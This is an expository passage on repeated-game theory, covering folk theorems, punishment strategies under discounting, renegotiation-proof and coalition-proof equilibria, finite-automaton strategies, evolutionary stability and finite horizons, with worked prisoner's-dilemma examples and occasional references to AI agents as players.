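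In the game with X, one round of punishment is enough at every level. Starting in the round when it should punish, an agent that does so receives −1, 3, 3, …, while one that fails to punish receives 1, 0, 3, …. In total payoff, the agent that fails to punish is 2 ahead after the first round and 1 behind after every later round. The same comparison applies at each level, so no punishment in the chain has to be longer than the one before.

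With this target the chain also works under discounting, if δ ≥ 2/3. Other games and targets are less forgiving.

### Why the chain can break under discounting

Fudenberg and Maskin show the difficulty with a two-agent game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. Each agent can open or block.

| | Agent 2 opens | Agent 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 opens | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Agent 1 blocks | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

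An agent's best response to a blocker is to open, which gives it 0, so the minmax payoff is 0. The folk theorem should therefore cover a payoff of 0.1 for each agent, which they can reach by using a shared signal so that both open with probability 0.55 and both block otherwise. Both would do better if they always opened, but this plan tests the range of payoffs the method can support.

An agent can gain 1 by opening when the signal is "block". Punishment lowers its payoff by only 0.1 per round, the difference between its target and minmax payoffs, so without discounting the punishment must last 11 rounds to leave the agent strictly worse off. The punisher gets −2 per round during those 11 rounds but could get 1 immediately by opening, so deterring it from opening takes a threat of 241 rounds of punishment. The agent who would carry out the 241-round punishment must in turn be threatened with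 5,071 rounds, and each further level is about 21 times as long as the one before.

The overtaking criterion allows ever-longer punishments because it gives a loss in round 5,000 the same weight as a loss today. Under discounting, even an endless punishment causes only a limited loss. An agent held to its minmax payoff forever loses 0.1 per round, which at δ = 0.99 has a present value of less than 10. Carrying out the 11-round punishment would lose it around 20, so the chain fails at its second level. At δ = 0.999, a 274-round punishment is enough for the second level, but no punishment is long enough for the third. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the δ required at successive levels tends to 1, so for every δ below 1 the chain fails at some level.

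The method fails here, but the payoff can still be achieved. Under discounting, the agents never need punishments that grow with the history of offences. Sorin describes a result of Dilip Abreu's for equilibria without randomisation. Any path that some subgame-perfect equilibrium supports can also be supported by a simple plan, which consists of the agreed path and one punishment path per agent. Whenever an agent deviates from the agreed path or from any of the punishments, play switches to the start of that agent's own punishment path, regardless of how or when it deviated. Two agents therefore need three paths, and each punishment path can be that of the equilibrium that is worst for the agent being punished.

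### Reverting to a stage-game equilibrium

The simplest credible threat is to play an equilibrium of the stage game forever after a deviation. Grim play in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. James Friedman proved in 1971 that such a threat supports any feasible payoffs that give every agent strictly more than that equilibrium does, if δ is close enough to 1. Agents are willing to carry out the punishment because each is already playing its best reply. The argument works under all three criteria, as *Repeated Games* notes, so it is a good first choice when it is unclear which criterion applies.

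The threshold can depend heavily on the number of agents. In an exercise of Modica's, n identical firms face linear demand and agree to restrict output to maximize their joint profit. They threaten to return to ordinary competition if any firm cheats. The exercise's profit formulas imply a required δ of 0.53 for two firms, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the joint profit, but a cheat can still capture a large part of the market.

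If the stage game has several equilibria, the agents can choose the threat according to who deviated. Take a game of chicken. If both agents yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, both get 0. Suppose they agree to yield. A threat to play the equilibrium in which agent 1 insists would not deter agent 1, who would get 7 forever. They could threaten the equilibrium in which both randomise, which gives each about 4.67, and the threshold would be 3/7. If instead the deviator yields forever while the other agent insists, the deviator gets 2 and the threshold falls to 1/5.

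*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this stronger form of the theorem, which covers all feasible payoffs that give each agent strictly more than its own worst stage-game equilibrium. The paper then recreates the threat in games with a known last round by having agents pay deposits that they lose if someone deviates.

Reversion cannot support payoffs below the stage-game equilibrium. In the game with X, suppose agent 1 exploits agent 2 in four rounds out of five and they cooperate in the fifth. Agent 2 averages 0.6, which is above its minmax payoff of 0. But the only stage-game equilibrium gives it 1, so reversion would leave it better off. Supporting payoffs this low requires a harsher punishment.

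### Two agents: both punish at once

Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for two agents avoids the chain. After either agent deviates, both spend N rounds playing the action that holds the other to its minmax payoff, then return to the agreed path. If either deviates during the punishment, the N rounds start again.

The punishment doesn't need to distinguish the offender from the punisher, because both agents suffer and both want it to end. An agent that refuses to take part gets at most its minmax payoff in that round, because the other agent holds it there, and then has to go through all N rounds. Refusing is therefore unprofitable as long as the whole future, starting from the first round of punishment, is worth at least the minmax payoff. The construction reaches every feasible payoff strictly above the minmax because, for a patient enough agent, the return to the agreed path makes up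 for the N rounds, however unpleasant they are.

In the game of opening and blocking, the plan works with one round of punishment if δ ≥ 10/11, whereas an endless hierarchy of punishments fails at every δ below 1. Under the plan, both agents block for one round after a deviation. The future from that round on is worth −(1 − δ) + 0.1δ, which is at least 0 if δ ≥ 10/11. The same condition stops agents from deviating in the first place.

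Sorin and Modica both prove that, under discounting, it is enough to check such a plan against agents that deviate in a single round and then comply. The distant part of a longer deviation contributes almost nothing to the payoff, so if the whole deviation is profitable, some finite part of it must be too, and so must the last single step of that part. This shortcut fails for the limit average. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate whatever happens, no single defection changes the defector's average, but defecting forever raises it from 3 to 5.

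### The example with X, worked through

In the game with X, the construction says that both agents play X for N rounds after a deviation. Start with N = 1. An agent tempted to defect compares these streams:

cooperate: 3, 3, 3, …

defect: 5, −1, 3, …

Defecting gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next round. It does not pay if 4δ ≥ 2, so deterrence needs δ ≥ 1/2. An agent that should play X, but would rather defect, compares these:

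play X: −1, 3, 3, …

defect: 0, −1, 3, …

It gains 1 now and loses 4 in the next round, so credibility needs only δ ≥ 1/4.

With N = 2, the defector loses 4 in each of two rounds, so deterrence needs 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 2, or δ of at least about 0.37. Credibility becomes harder to achieve because an agent that refuses to carry out the punishment in the first round gains 1 immediately but doesn't lose 4 until two rounds later. In the round between, it gets −1 whether or not it refused. Credibility therefore needs 4δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least 1/2. For general N, deterrence needs 4(δ + δ² + … + δ^N) ≥ 2 and credibility needs 4δ^N ≥ 1.

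| Rounds of X | Deterrence needs δ ≥ | Credibility needs δ ≥ | The plan needs δ ≥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Lengthening the punishment soon makes the plan worse. Rounds after the second add little deterrence, but they delay the return to cooperation, which is the agents' only reason to carry out the punishment. A designer who checked only deterrence would choose ten rounds and conclude that δ = 0.4 was more than enough, but neither agent would carry out the punishment at that δ.

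Punishments of one and two rounds both need 1/2, which is no better than grim play. A length between them does better. After each round of X, let a public coin decide whether the agents play another round of it or go back to cooperating. If anyone deviates, the next round is X for certain. At the start of a punishment the future is then worth

(5δ − 2) / (2 − δ)

This is at least 0, the minmax payoff, exactly when δ ≥ 2/5, and deterrence then holds as well. No punishment can lower this threshold, because a defector can always take 5 now and secure 0 in every later round, so constant cooperation needs 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ). The coin makes the threat credible at the same δ at which the empty threat of X forever would have deterred. The earlier deployment example, with a continuation probability of 0.4 and no time preference, is exactly at this threshold. Grim cooperation failed there, but with X available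 cooperation is just possible.

How much a harsher punishment helps depends on the game. Modica has a similar example with three levels of output. Each agent gets 10 if both show restraint, 7 under ordinary competition, and loses 15 if both flood the market. An agent that cheats while the other shows restraint gets 15. Reverting to competition deters cheating only if δ ≥ 5/8. One round of flooding would deter it if δ ≥ 1/5, but the agents would carry out that punishment only if δ ≥ 3/5, so the harsher punishment lowers the required δ only slightly.

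Under the other two criteria, the same plan needs no threshold and works for every N ≥ 1. Under overtaking, compliance is strictly better, which gives the agents a positive reason to punish. With N = 1, a single defection leaves the defector 2 behind in total, and a refusal to play X leaves the agent 3 behind. Each extra round of punishment adds 4 to the defector's loss, bringing it to 6 for N = 2, while the loss from refusing in the first round of punishment stays at 3. The limit average gives no positive reason to punish, because a single defection or refusal makes no difference to it. Under that criterion, the plan rules out only persistent cheating. An agent that defects whenever the other cooperates, and plays its part in each punishment, averages 2 for N = 1 and 1 for N = 2. An agent that refuses forever averages 0.

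### Three or more agents: rewards for punishers

Mutual punishment does not extend to larger groups, because the action that helps to punish one agent may be the wrong one for punishing another. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the folk theorem fails. Three agents each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if all three choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. Any two agents can hold the third to 0 by choosing different letters, so the minmax payoff is 0. But every subgame-perfect equilibrium under discounting gives each agent at least 1/4.

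To see why, let w be the lowest payoff in any such equilibrium, and consider the first round of play. Each agent chooses A with some probability. Of three probabilities, at least two must lie on the same side of 1/2 (or on it), so two agents both lean towards the same letter. The remaining agent can choose that letter and match them with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2. It then gets at least 1/4 in this round and at least w afterwards. Since deviating must not pay,

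w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw

and so w ≥ 1/4. The trouble is that the three agents always receive the same payoff. Whatever hurts a deviator hurts its punishers as much, and no one can reward them without rewarding the deviator too. Under the limit average a payoff of 0 is possible all the same, because there punishers need no reward, so the set of equilibrium payoffs jumps at δ = 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases with a condition called full dimensionality. The set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are agents. In the example it is a line, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), when it should be a solid. With full dimensionality it is possible to raise one agent's payoff slightly and leave the others' unchanged. The plan then has three phases, with payoffs measured from the minmax:

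- **A.** The agents play the agreed outcome, which gives agent i a payoff of vᵢ.
- **B.** If agent j deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds.
- **C.** From then on they play an outcome that gives agent j a payoff slightly below vⱼ. Every other agent also gets slightly less than its original payoff, but with a bonus of ε per round on top.

An agent that deviates in phase B or C becomes the new target, and phase B starts again for it.

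The length of phase B, N, depends on the most an agent can get in one round. If that is 5, and the agent gets 0.5 per round in phase C when it is the target, then 1 + N must exceed 5/0.5, so phase B lasts ten rounds. The target has no reason to resist, since it can get no more than its minmax payoff and would only restart the count. The punishers comply because they receive the bonus ε in every round for the rest of the game, and a patient enough agent values that above any finite loss, however small ε is. Suppose that an agent loses 6 per round by punishing for ten rounds and that ε is 0.1. The bonus alone makes up for this loss only if δ is above about 0.998. The true requirement is milder, because a punisher that refuses also becomes a target.

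The bonus makes agents willing to carry out punishments, as threats of ever longer punishment do under the overtaking criterion. It can do this at a fixed δ because it arrives after a punishment of fixed length, no matter how many agents have deviated before.

Sometimes the harshest punishment requires the punishers to randomise, which is hard to enforce because the other agents see a punisher's action but not the probabilities behind it. If one action gives the punisher a higher immediate payoff, it will always choose that action, and the target can exploit this predictability. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by adjusting the punisher's bonus. If a punisher gained 1 in a round by choosing the action with the higher payoff, the plan cuts its later payoff by an amount worth exactly 1, which is about 0.01 per round at δ = 0.99. The punisher is then indifferent between its actions, so it loses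 nothing by randomising as the plan requires. The adjustment is unnecessary if the agents can inspect one another's randomising devices after the round.

### A weaker condition

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) replaces full dimensionality with a weaker condition that is enough for the argument, which is that no two agents have equivalent utilities. Two agents have equivalent utilities if multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive constant and adding a constant gives the other's payoffs. Such agents rank all outcomes and lotteries over outcomes the same way.

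For example, suppose three agents divide a fixed total of 6 in every round. Their payoffs lie in a plane, so full dimensionality fails, but no two of them have the same interests. If the agreed division is (2, 2, 2) and agent 1 deviates, the agents can punish it and then move to (1.8, 2.1, 2.1). After punishing agent 2 or agent 3, they can move to (2.1, 1.8, 2.1) or (2.1, 2.1, 1.8), respectively. Each agent gets less after its own punishment than after anyone else's, and less than under the original agreement. The proof uses only these two properties and payoffs above the minmax. Abreu and colleagues show that suitable payoffs exist whenever no two agents have equivalent utilities (and none is indifferent to everything). Nash equilibrium only has to deter one deviator at a time, so the agents' rewards don't need to be set separately.

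Their punishments have a random length, as with the coin in the example with X. The others hold the deviator to its minmax payoff for one round, and after each round the punishment continues with probability q. With payoffs again measured from the minmax, an agent's best one-round payoff must be smaller than the product of its later payoff as a former target and one plus the expected number of punishment rounds. Every round of punishment is alike, so a single test covers them all. They also note that Fudenberg and Maskin's construction overlooks agreed payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set, a small error that they suggest is easy to repair.

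The condition is often necessary as well. If no two agents can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time, the folk theorem fails whenever two agents have equivalent utilities. If both can be held to those payoffs at once, the theorem may still hold despite their equivalent utilities, which is why two-agent games don't need the condition.

Two AI agents that work for the same owner and receive the same score fail this condition because their utilities are equivalent. A group that includes such a pair may be unable to punish either agent as harshly as the minmax payoff suggests. Wen's extension, which Abreu and colleagues summarise, therefore replaces the minmax payoff with the *effective* minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which a combination of actions can hold an agent when any one agent with equivalent utilities, itself included, may switch to a best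 reply. It is 1/4 in the game with A and B. With this floor, the folk theorem holds for patient agents without any condition on their interests.

### The theorems side by side

All the results below assume that agents observe one another's actions perfectly. They guarantee that the strategies exist, but none provides an efficient way to compute them in a large game. Every result requires the target payoffs to be feasible. Under discounting, how close δ must be to 1 depends on the game and on those payoffs.

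| Result | Criterion | Payoffs covered | Further conditions | Equilibrium | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original folk theorem | Limit average | At least the minmax | None | Nash | Minmax forever |
| Original folk theorem, discounted | Discounted | Strictly above the minmax | δ near 1 | Nash | Minmax forever |
| Aumann and Shapley; Rubinstein | Limit average | At least the minmax | None | Subgame perfect | Minmax for a limited time |
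| Rubinstein | Overtaking | Strictly above the minmax | None | Subgame perfect | Punishment of non-punishers |
| Friedman | All three | Strictly above a stage-game equilibrium | δ near 1 if discounted | Subgame perfect | That equilibrium forever |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, two agents | Discounted | Strictly above the minmax | δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | Both minmax each other, then return |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, three or more | Discounted | Strictly above the minmax | δ near 1, full dimensionality | Subgame perfect | Minmax, then a bonus for punishers |
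| Abreu and colleagues | Discounted | Strictly above the minmax | δ near 1, no two agents with equivalent utilities | Subgame perfect | Minmax for a random time, then payoffs that favour punishers |
| Wen | Discounted | Strictly above the effective minmax | δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | Depends on which agents share interests |

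## Testing cooperation against coalitions, renegotiation and invading strategies

Subgame perfection requires that no agent can gain by deviating alone while the others keep to the plan. Agents that can exchange messages may also deviate as a group or agree to cancel a punishment, and their owners may replace them with different programs. Game theorists have stricter tests for these cases, and how much cooperation passes them depends partly on the payoff criterion.

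### Coalitions

In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of agents of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains. The equilibrium is *strong perfect* if this holds after every history. Grim play in the prisoner's dilemma is strong when agents are patient, because no joint plan gives both more than the 3 they each get by cooperating. It is not strong perfect, because after a defection both agents would gain by dropping the punishment together.

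Rubinstein (1980), in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, proves that under the limit average, strong and strong perfect equilibria support exactly the same payoffs, as long as a deviating group cannot randomise jointly. With two agents, this is because they can replace an endless punishment with a temporary one. A temporary punishment leaves both long-run averages unchanged, so the pair gains nothing by cancelling the punishment.

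Perfection does matter under the overtaking criterion, as Rubinstein shows with an example. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses an advertising game for a related purpose, and the same game shows how perfection can matter. Two firms can advertise heavily ("high"), advertise little ("low"), or run "dirty" advertising that turns a rival's high profile against it.

| | Firm 2: high | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: dirty |
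|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: high | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Firm 1: low | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1: dirty | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the firms take turns, one advertising high while the other stays low, so that each averages 1.5. A firm can gain 2 by going dirty in its low round. If its rival then goes dirty forever, the cheating firm gets at most 0 per round, and one round later its running total is lower than if it had kept taking turns. The two firms can't both do better by deviating together either, because no outcome gives them more than 3 in total. Taking turns under this threat is therefore a strong equilibrium under the overtaking criterion.

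However, no pair of finite machines is strong perfect under overtaking in this game. In any round with dirty advertising, both firms could do better by switching from (0, 0) to (1, 1) or from (2, −2) to (3, 0). A gain in one round is enough to make a joint deviation worthwhile, so no punishment can include dirty advertising. But a firm whose rival never goes dirty can get at least 2 in every round, and the firms cannot both average 2 because their payoffs add up to at most 3. Farrell and Maskin find that no strong perfect equilibrium exists under discounting either. Under the limit average, taking turns is still strong perfect, because a limited spell of dirty advertising changes neither firm's average.

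In some games, the coalition test rules out every agreement under every payoff criterion. If three agents divide 6 in each round by majority vote, any fixed division gives some pair a combined share of at most 4. That pair can instead vote to take all 6 in every round, and the third agent cannot retaliate.

### Renegotiation

Two agents are most tempted to deviate jointly during a punishment that hurts both. Farrell and Maskin argue that this makes permanent mutual defection a doubtful threat. If the agents believe they can sustain cooperation, one of them can respond to a single defection by proposing that they ignore it and keep cooperating. An agent that expects this has little to fear from defecting.

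A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no continuation it prescribes after any history is strictly better for both agents than another of its continuations. Constant mutual defection passes because it has only one continuation. Grim play fails because its continuations give each agent 3 after some histories and 1 after others.

To pass, a punishment has to leave the punisher at least as well off as before. In the prisoner's dilemma a *penance* does this. The deviator cooperates while the other agent defects, which gives them 0 and 5, and then both return to cooperation. With one round of penance, an agent tempted to defect compares these streams:

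cooperate: 3, 3, 3, …

defect: 5, 0, 3, …

Defecting gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so deterrence needs 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. An agent that owes a penance compares these:

do penance: 0, 3, 3, …

refuse: 1, 0, 3, …

A player who refuses the penance gains 1 immediately and loses 3 one round later, so δ ≥ 1/3 is enough to make the player comply. If the penance lasts N rounds, deterring defection requires 3(δ + … + δ^N) ≥ 2, and making the player comply with the penance requires 3δ^N ≥ 1.

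| Rounds of penance | Deterrence needs δ ≥ | Compliance needs δ ≥ | The plan needs δ ≥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Two rounds is the best fixed length, but it still needs more patience than the 1/2 of grim play. The gap comes from the fixed length. If a fair public coin decides when the penance ends, as in the earlier plan with X, the deviator's score at the start of the penance is

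3δ / (2 − δ)

This payoff is at least 1, the deviator's minmax payoff, exactly when δ ≥ 1/2, and the penance deters deviation under the same condition. During a penance, the punisher always scores more than 3 and the deviator less than 3, so they never both want to cancel it.

Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that patient agents can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome in a renegotiation-proof equilibrium, using punishments that benefit the punisher. This disproved Joseph Farrell's conjecture that only constant defection would meet the requirement in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, confirm that the requirement does not raise the δ that cooperation needs in this game.

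Under the limit average, any temporary punishment survives renegotiation because cancelling it would raise neither player's average. Only permanent punishments, such as grim play, fail. Under overtaking, a spell of mutual defection fails because both players' running totals would end up higher without it. One round of penance survives, and it deters defection because the defector's total ends up 1 lower than if it had kept cooperating.

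In the game with the action X, the test undoes much of what X achieved. A joint spell of X lowered the threshold for cooperation to 2/5, but both agents would rather skip it. By Farrell and Maskin's reasoning, the first round of the worst punishment must give the punisher at least its agreed payoff, here 3. If the deviator cooperates and the punisher mixes defection with X, the punisher can play X at most one time in three. The deviator can then secure 2/3 by defecting, so cooperation needs at least

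δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 2/3) = 6/13 ≈ 0.46

The earlier deployment, with a continuation probability of 0.4, falls short of this, so cooperation fails there if the agents can renegotiate.

Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for patient agents. For each agent, there must be a pair of actions that keeps that agent below its agreed payoff, even if it plays its best reply, while giving the other agent at least its own agreed payoff. The condition is sufficient and, apart from borderline cases, necessary. In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther found a mistaken step in the proof, but the result stands.

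In other games the condition can rule out a great deal. Suppose two agents play stone-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss or tie pays 0. Playing at random yields 1/3 each, while taking turns at winning would yield 1/2 each. To punish agent 1, agent 2 must choose some mixture of the three moves. Agent 1 can respond with the move that beats agent 2's most likely move, and so win as often as agent 2 plays it. Agent 2 cannot win more often than that, since each move of agent 1 loses to only one of agent 2's. The same is true with the roles reversed, so a punisher can never get more than the agent it punishes, and only the outcome of 1/3 each survives, however patient the agents are.

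Such games are exceptional. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that, for almost all payoffs in finite two-agent games, some weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is efficient when δ is near 1. But the test may exclude very unequal divisions. In Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms that choose quantities, each firm must get more than 1/9 of the joint profit for the two to earn the full monopoly profit. If the firms compete on price, each needs almost a third.

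Weak renegotiation-proofness only compares an equilibrium's continuations with each other. Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, under which no continuation may be worse for both agents than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient agents, the efficient payoffs also meet the strong version, but in the price-setting game no payoffs do.

Whether either version is convincing depends on what happens to the original agreement when agents renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin assume that it lapses. They also describe a model of Geir Asheim's in which either agent can insist on restoring it at any time. An agent could then falsely offer forgiveness, exploit the other's return to cooperation, and escape punishment by invoking the old agreement. This risk may stop the other agent from accepting the offer. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions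 are the right ones for three or more agents, because a subgroup could renegotiate on its own.

### Simple machines

Agents may also drop a punishment they never use if they prefer simpler strategies. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) has each player choose a finite machine. Players care first about the limit average payoff, and between machines with the same average they prefer the one with fewer states. If both choose the grim machine, neither machine ever enters its punishment state, so each player can delete that state and still average 3. However, the remaining machine can only cooperate, which gives the other player a reason to defect.

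Rubinstein's solution requires that neither player, at any stage of play, wants to switch to a machine with a higher average payoff, or to one with the same average and fewer states. Constant mutual cooperation is never a solution. In the repeating part of any solution, both machines change their actions at the same time. The only remaining solutions in the running game are constant defection and cycles in which the agents take turns exploiting each other and both average above 1.

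A two-state machine can carry out the simplest such cycle. It defects in state A until the other agent cooperates, then moves to state B, where it cooperates once and returns to A. If one agent starts in A and the other in B, they alternate between (5, 0) and (0, 5), and each averages 2.5. An agent that defects when it should cooperate keeps its partner in A and gets 1 per round until it cooperates. This threat survives because it uses a state that the machine already needs for the cycle.

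Cooperation can return if owners choose their machines once and cannot simplify them later. Suppose both machines defect for two rounds, then cooperate, and answer any later defection by repeating the opening. A two-state machine cannot count the two rounds, so neither owner can delete a state without spoiling the opening. The average payoff is still 3, since two bad rounds do not affect it. Rubinstein gives a similar example with a shorter opening but rejects it as a solution, because both players would want to delete the states used in the opening once it is over.

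### Invading strategies

Evolutionary tests check whether a strategy used by nearly everyone in a large population can keep out a small group of mutants, who use a different strategy, when strategies with higher payoffs spread. The common strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every mutant strategy, it earns more than the mutant strategy when both face the common strategy, or earns the same there but more when both face the mutant strategy.

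Suppose mutants that play grim enter a population that always defects. A mutant gets 0 in the first round against an incumbent and 1 in each later round, while two mutants who meet get 3 per round. Under the limit average, the first-round loss doesn't affect a mutant's payoff, so the mutants do better than the incumbents however rare they are. Under discounting, they do better only if they make up at least about 6% of the population at δ = 0.9, or 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

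Mutants use the initial cooperation as a secret handshake to recognise one another. In *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, Norman (2018) proves a related instability for strategies that, like grim play, can lock agents into permanent mutual defection. The test is whether a set of strategies survives every kind of small mistake. Under the limit average these strategies fail this test, because an agent can try cooperating again after a breakdown without lowering its payoff. For a fixed δ, a failed attempt lowers the agent's payoff, and the attempt isn't worth making if mistakes are rare enough.

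Incumbents could protect an inefficient arrangement by punishing unfamiliar opening moves, but machines need extra states to do this. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, combine the limit average with a preference for simple machines and a modified definition of stability. They show that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive, which in the running game means mutual cooperation. Norman explains that simpler mutants replace machines that carry unused punishments, which leaves an inefficient population open to the handshake.

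This conclusion depends heavily on when complexity is counted. Binmore and Samuelson first compare average payoffs, including those that mutants earn from one another, and use complexity only to break remaining ties. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard definition, with complexity as part of the payoff from each match. A grim mutant that meets a constant defector then earns the same average as the defector but uses two states instead of one, so it does worse against the defector, and its gains from other mutants are never considered. Under this definition, the only evolutionarily stable machine is the one that always defects.

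Under discounting and without complexity costs, no strategy meets the standard definition of evolutionary stability. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) established this for strategies that do not randomise in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. For any such strategy, there is a mutant that behaves identically when it meets only the incumbents and itself, and differs only in situations that do not arise among them. The incumbents have no advantage over this mutant, so they cannot drive it out.

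Many strategies, cooperative and uncooperative, are still *neutrally stable*, meaning that a rare mutant can equal them but not beat them. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, explain why this gives limited protection. Their example starts from tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. Agents that always cooperate do equally well in this population, so their share x can drift upwards by chance. Once there are enough of them, constant defectors can invade. In the running game a defector scores 5 − 4δ against tit for tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else scores 3. It does better than they do if

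x > 1 − 1/(2δ)

or about 44% at δ = 0.9. More patience barely helps, since the share only rises to 50% under the limit average.

A population can also escape constant defection. Agents that defect first and then copy their partner's previous move score the same as constant defectors, so they can spread by drift. An unconditional cooperator scores 3δ against these copiers and 0 against constant defectors, while the rest of the population scores 1. At δ = 0.9, it can therefore invade once copiers make up more than 37% of the population.

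García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that such stepping stones lead out of every equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough and individual and collective interests conflict. The result holds however complex the strategies are. In their simulations, populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They argue that the amount of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how elaborate the strategies are.

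The drift requires that agents never encounter the situations in which the mutant behaves differently. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that when agents always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of play. Accidental defections then occur even in a cooperative population, and a mutant that responds to them differently from the incumbents earns a different payoff.

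## Checking the guarantee for very patient agents and distant end dates

The limit average and overtaking criteria apply to games that never end, played by agents who value a payoff a million rounds from now as much as one now. Real agents are at best very patient, and their interactions eventually stop. For them, a theorem proved without discounting is an approximation, either to a game with a discount factor δ close to 1 or to a long game with a last round. The approximation usually remains good under slight discounting, but it often fails when the agents know which round is the last.

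### Continuity at δ = 1

Consider the set of payoffs that subgame-perfect equilibria can yield at each δ, with the limit average standing in for δ = 1. This set is continuous at δ = 1 if

- every payoff in the limit-average set is the limit of equilibrium payoffs at discount factors that approach 1, and
- every limit of such discounted equilibrium payoffs belongs to the limit-average set.

In a repeated game, discounted equilibrium payoffs are feasible and give each agent at least its minmax payoff. The same is true of their limits as agents become more patient. The limit-average folk theorem covers all payoffs with these two properties, so it includes every such limit but may also include payoffs that are not limits of discounted equilibrium payoffs.

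Fudenberg and Maskin proved that it does not include too much either when there are two agents who observe each other's actions. The earlier three-round cycle, which gives agent 2 exactly its minmax payoff of 1, is not an equilibrium for any δ below 1. But patient agents can reach payoffs of 4.27 and 1.1, or get as close as they like to the cycle's 4.33 and 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, which needs three agents, is the earlier game of matching letters, A or B, in which all three always get the same payoff. Under the limit average, the agents can get 0.1 each by matching in one round out of ten, but with discounting the floor of 1/4 holds even at δ = 0.999999. Patience normally deters an agent from deviating because a one-round gain is small next to the future loss. Here the agent is already close to the worst that can happen to it, so as patience grows, the loss shrinks as fast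 as the gain.

Such games are exceptional because the agents' payoffs have to be identical, or at least equivalent, and almost any small change to the payoffs restores continuity (full dimensionality, the condition from the discussion of punishments, then holds). However, the change may matter only for extremely patient agents. Suppose each agent's payoffs differ from the common ones by at most 0.001. Two agents' equilibrium payoffs then differ by at most 0.002, and the argument behind the floor of 1/4 gives

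w ≥ 0.249 − 0.002/(1 − δ)

where w is the lowest equilibrium payoff of any agent. The bound is 0.229 at δ = 0.9 and 0.049 at δ = 0.99. Only at about δ = 0.992 does it stop excluding anything. For agents with nearly the same interests, "δ close to 1" means that 1 − δ is small even compared with the differences between them.

Continuity can also fail for Nash equilibrium, where threats need not be credible. Françoise Forges, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman found the first example, and Sorin gives a simpler one. Agents 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if they match, and agent 2 gets 1 if they do not. Agent 3 has no choice to make and gets 1 when both choose tails. With discounting, agents 1 and 2 must both randomise evenly in every round, so agent 3 gets 1/4. Under the limit average, they can alternate between both choosing tails and mismatching, which gives all three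 agents 1/2. Discounting rules this out because the agent due to lose a round could win it by switching, and the others cannot punish it, since 1/2 is its minmax payoff. Sorin shows that continuity never fails with two agents, or when some feasible outcome gives every agent strictly more than its minmax payoff.

Noisy observation can break continuity even in two-agent games, but that is a separate problem.

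### A known last round

Suppose two agents play the running prisoner's dilemma for exactly 100 rounds, and both know this. In round 100 neither can be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore gives each agent 1 per round. The same is true with 10,000 rounds, so the limit-average result does not apply to this game, however long it lasts.

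Empty threats do not help sustain cooperation either. Sorin proves that if every equilibrium of the stage game holds all agents to their minmax payoffs, every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game does too. If equilibrium play did depart from these payoffs, some agent could gain by deviating in the last round where this happened, and it would lose nothing afterwards because it was going to get only its minmax payoff anyway.

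The game with the extra action X is different, because mutual defection gives 1 while the minmax payoff is 0. Suppose the agents cooperate for 98 rounds and defect in the last two, and each threatens to play X until the end if the other deviates. An agent that defects in round 98 gains 2 but then loses 1 in each of the last two rounds, so it gains nothing overall. This is a Nash equilibrium with an average payoff of 2.96. It is not subgame perfect, since neither agent would carry out the threat in round 100. Because the stage game has only one equilibrium, the backward argument again leaves only constant defection.

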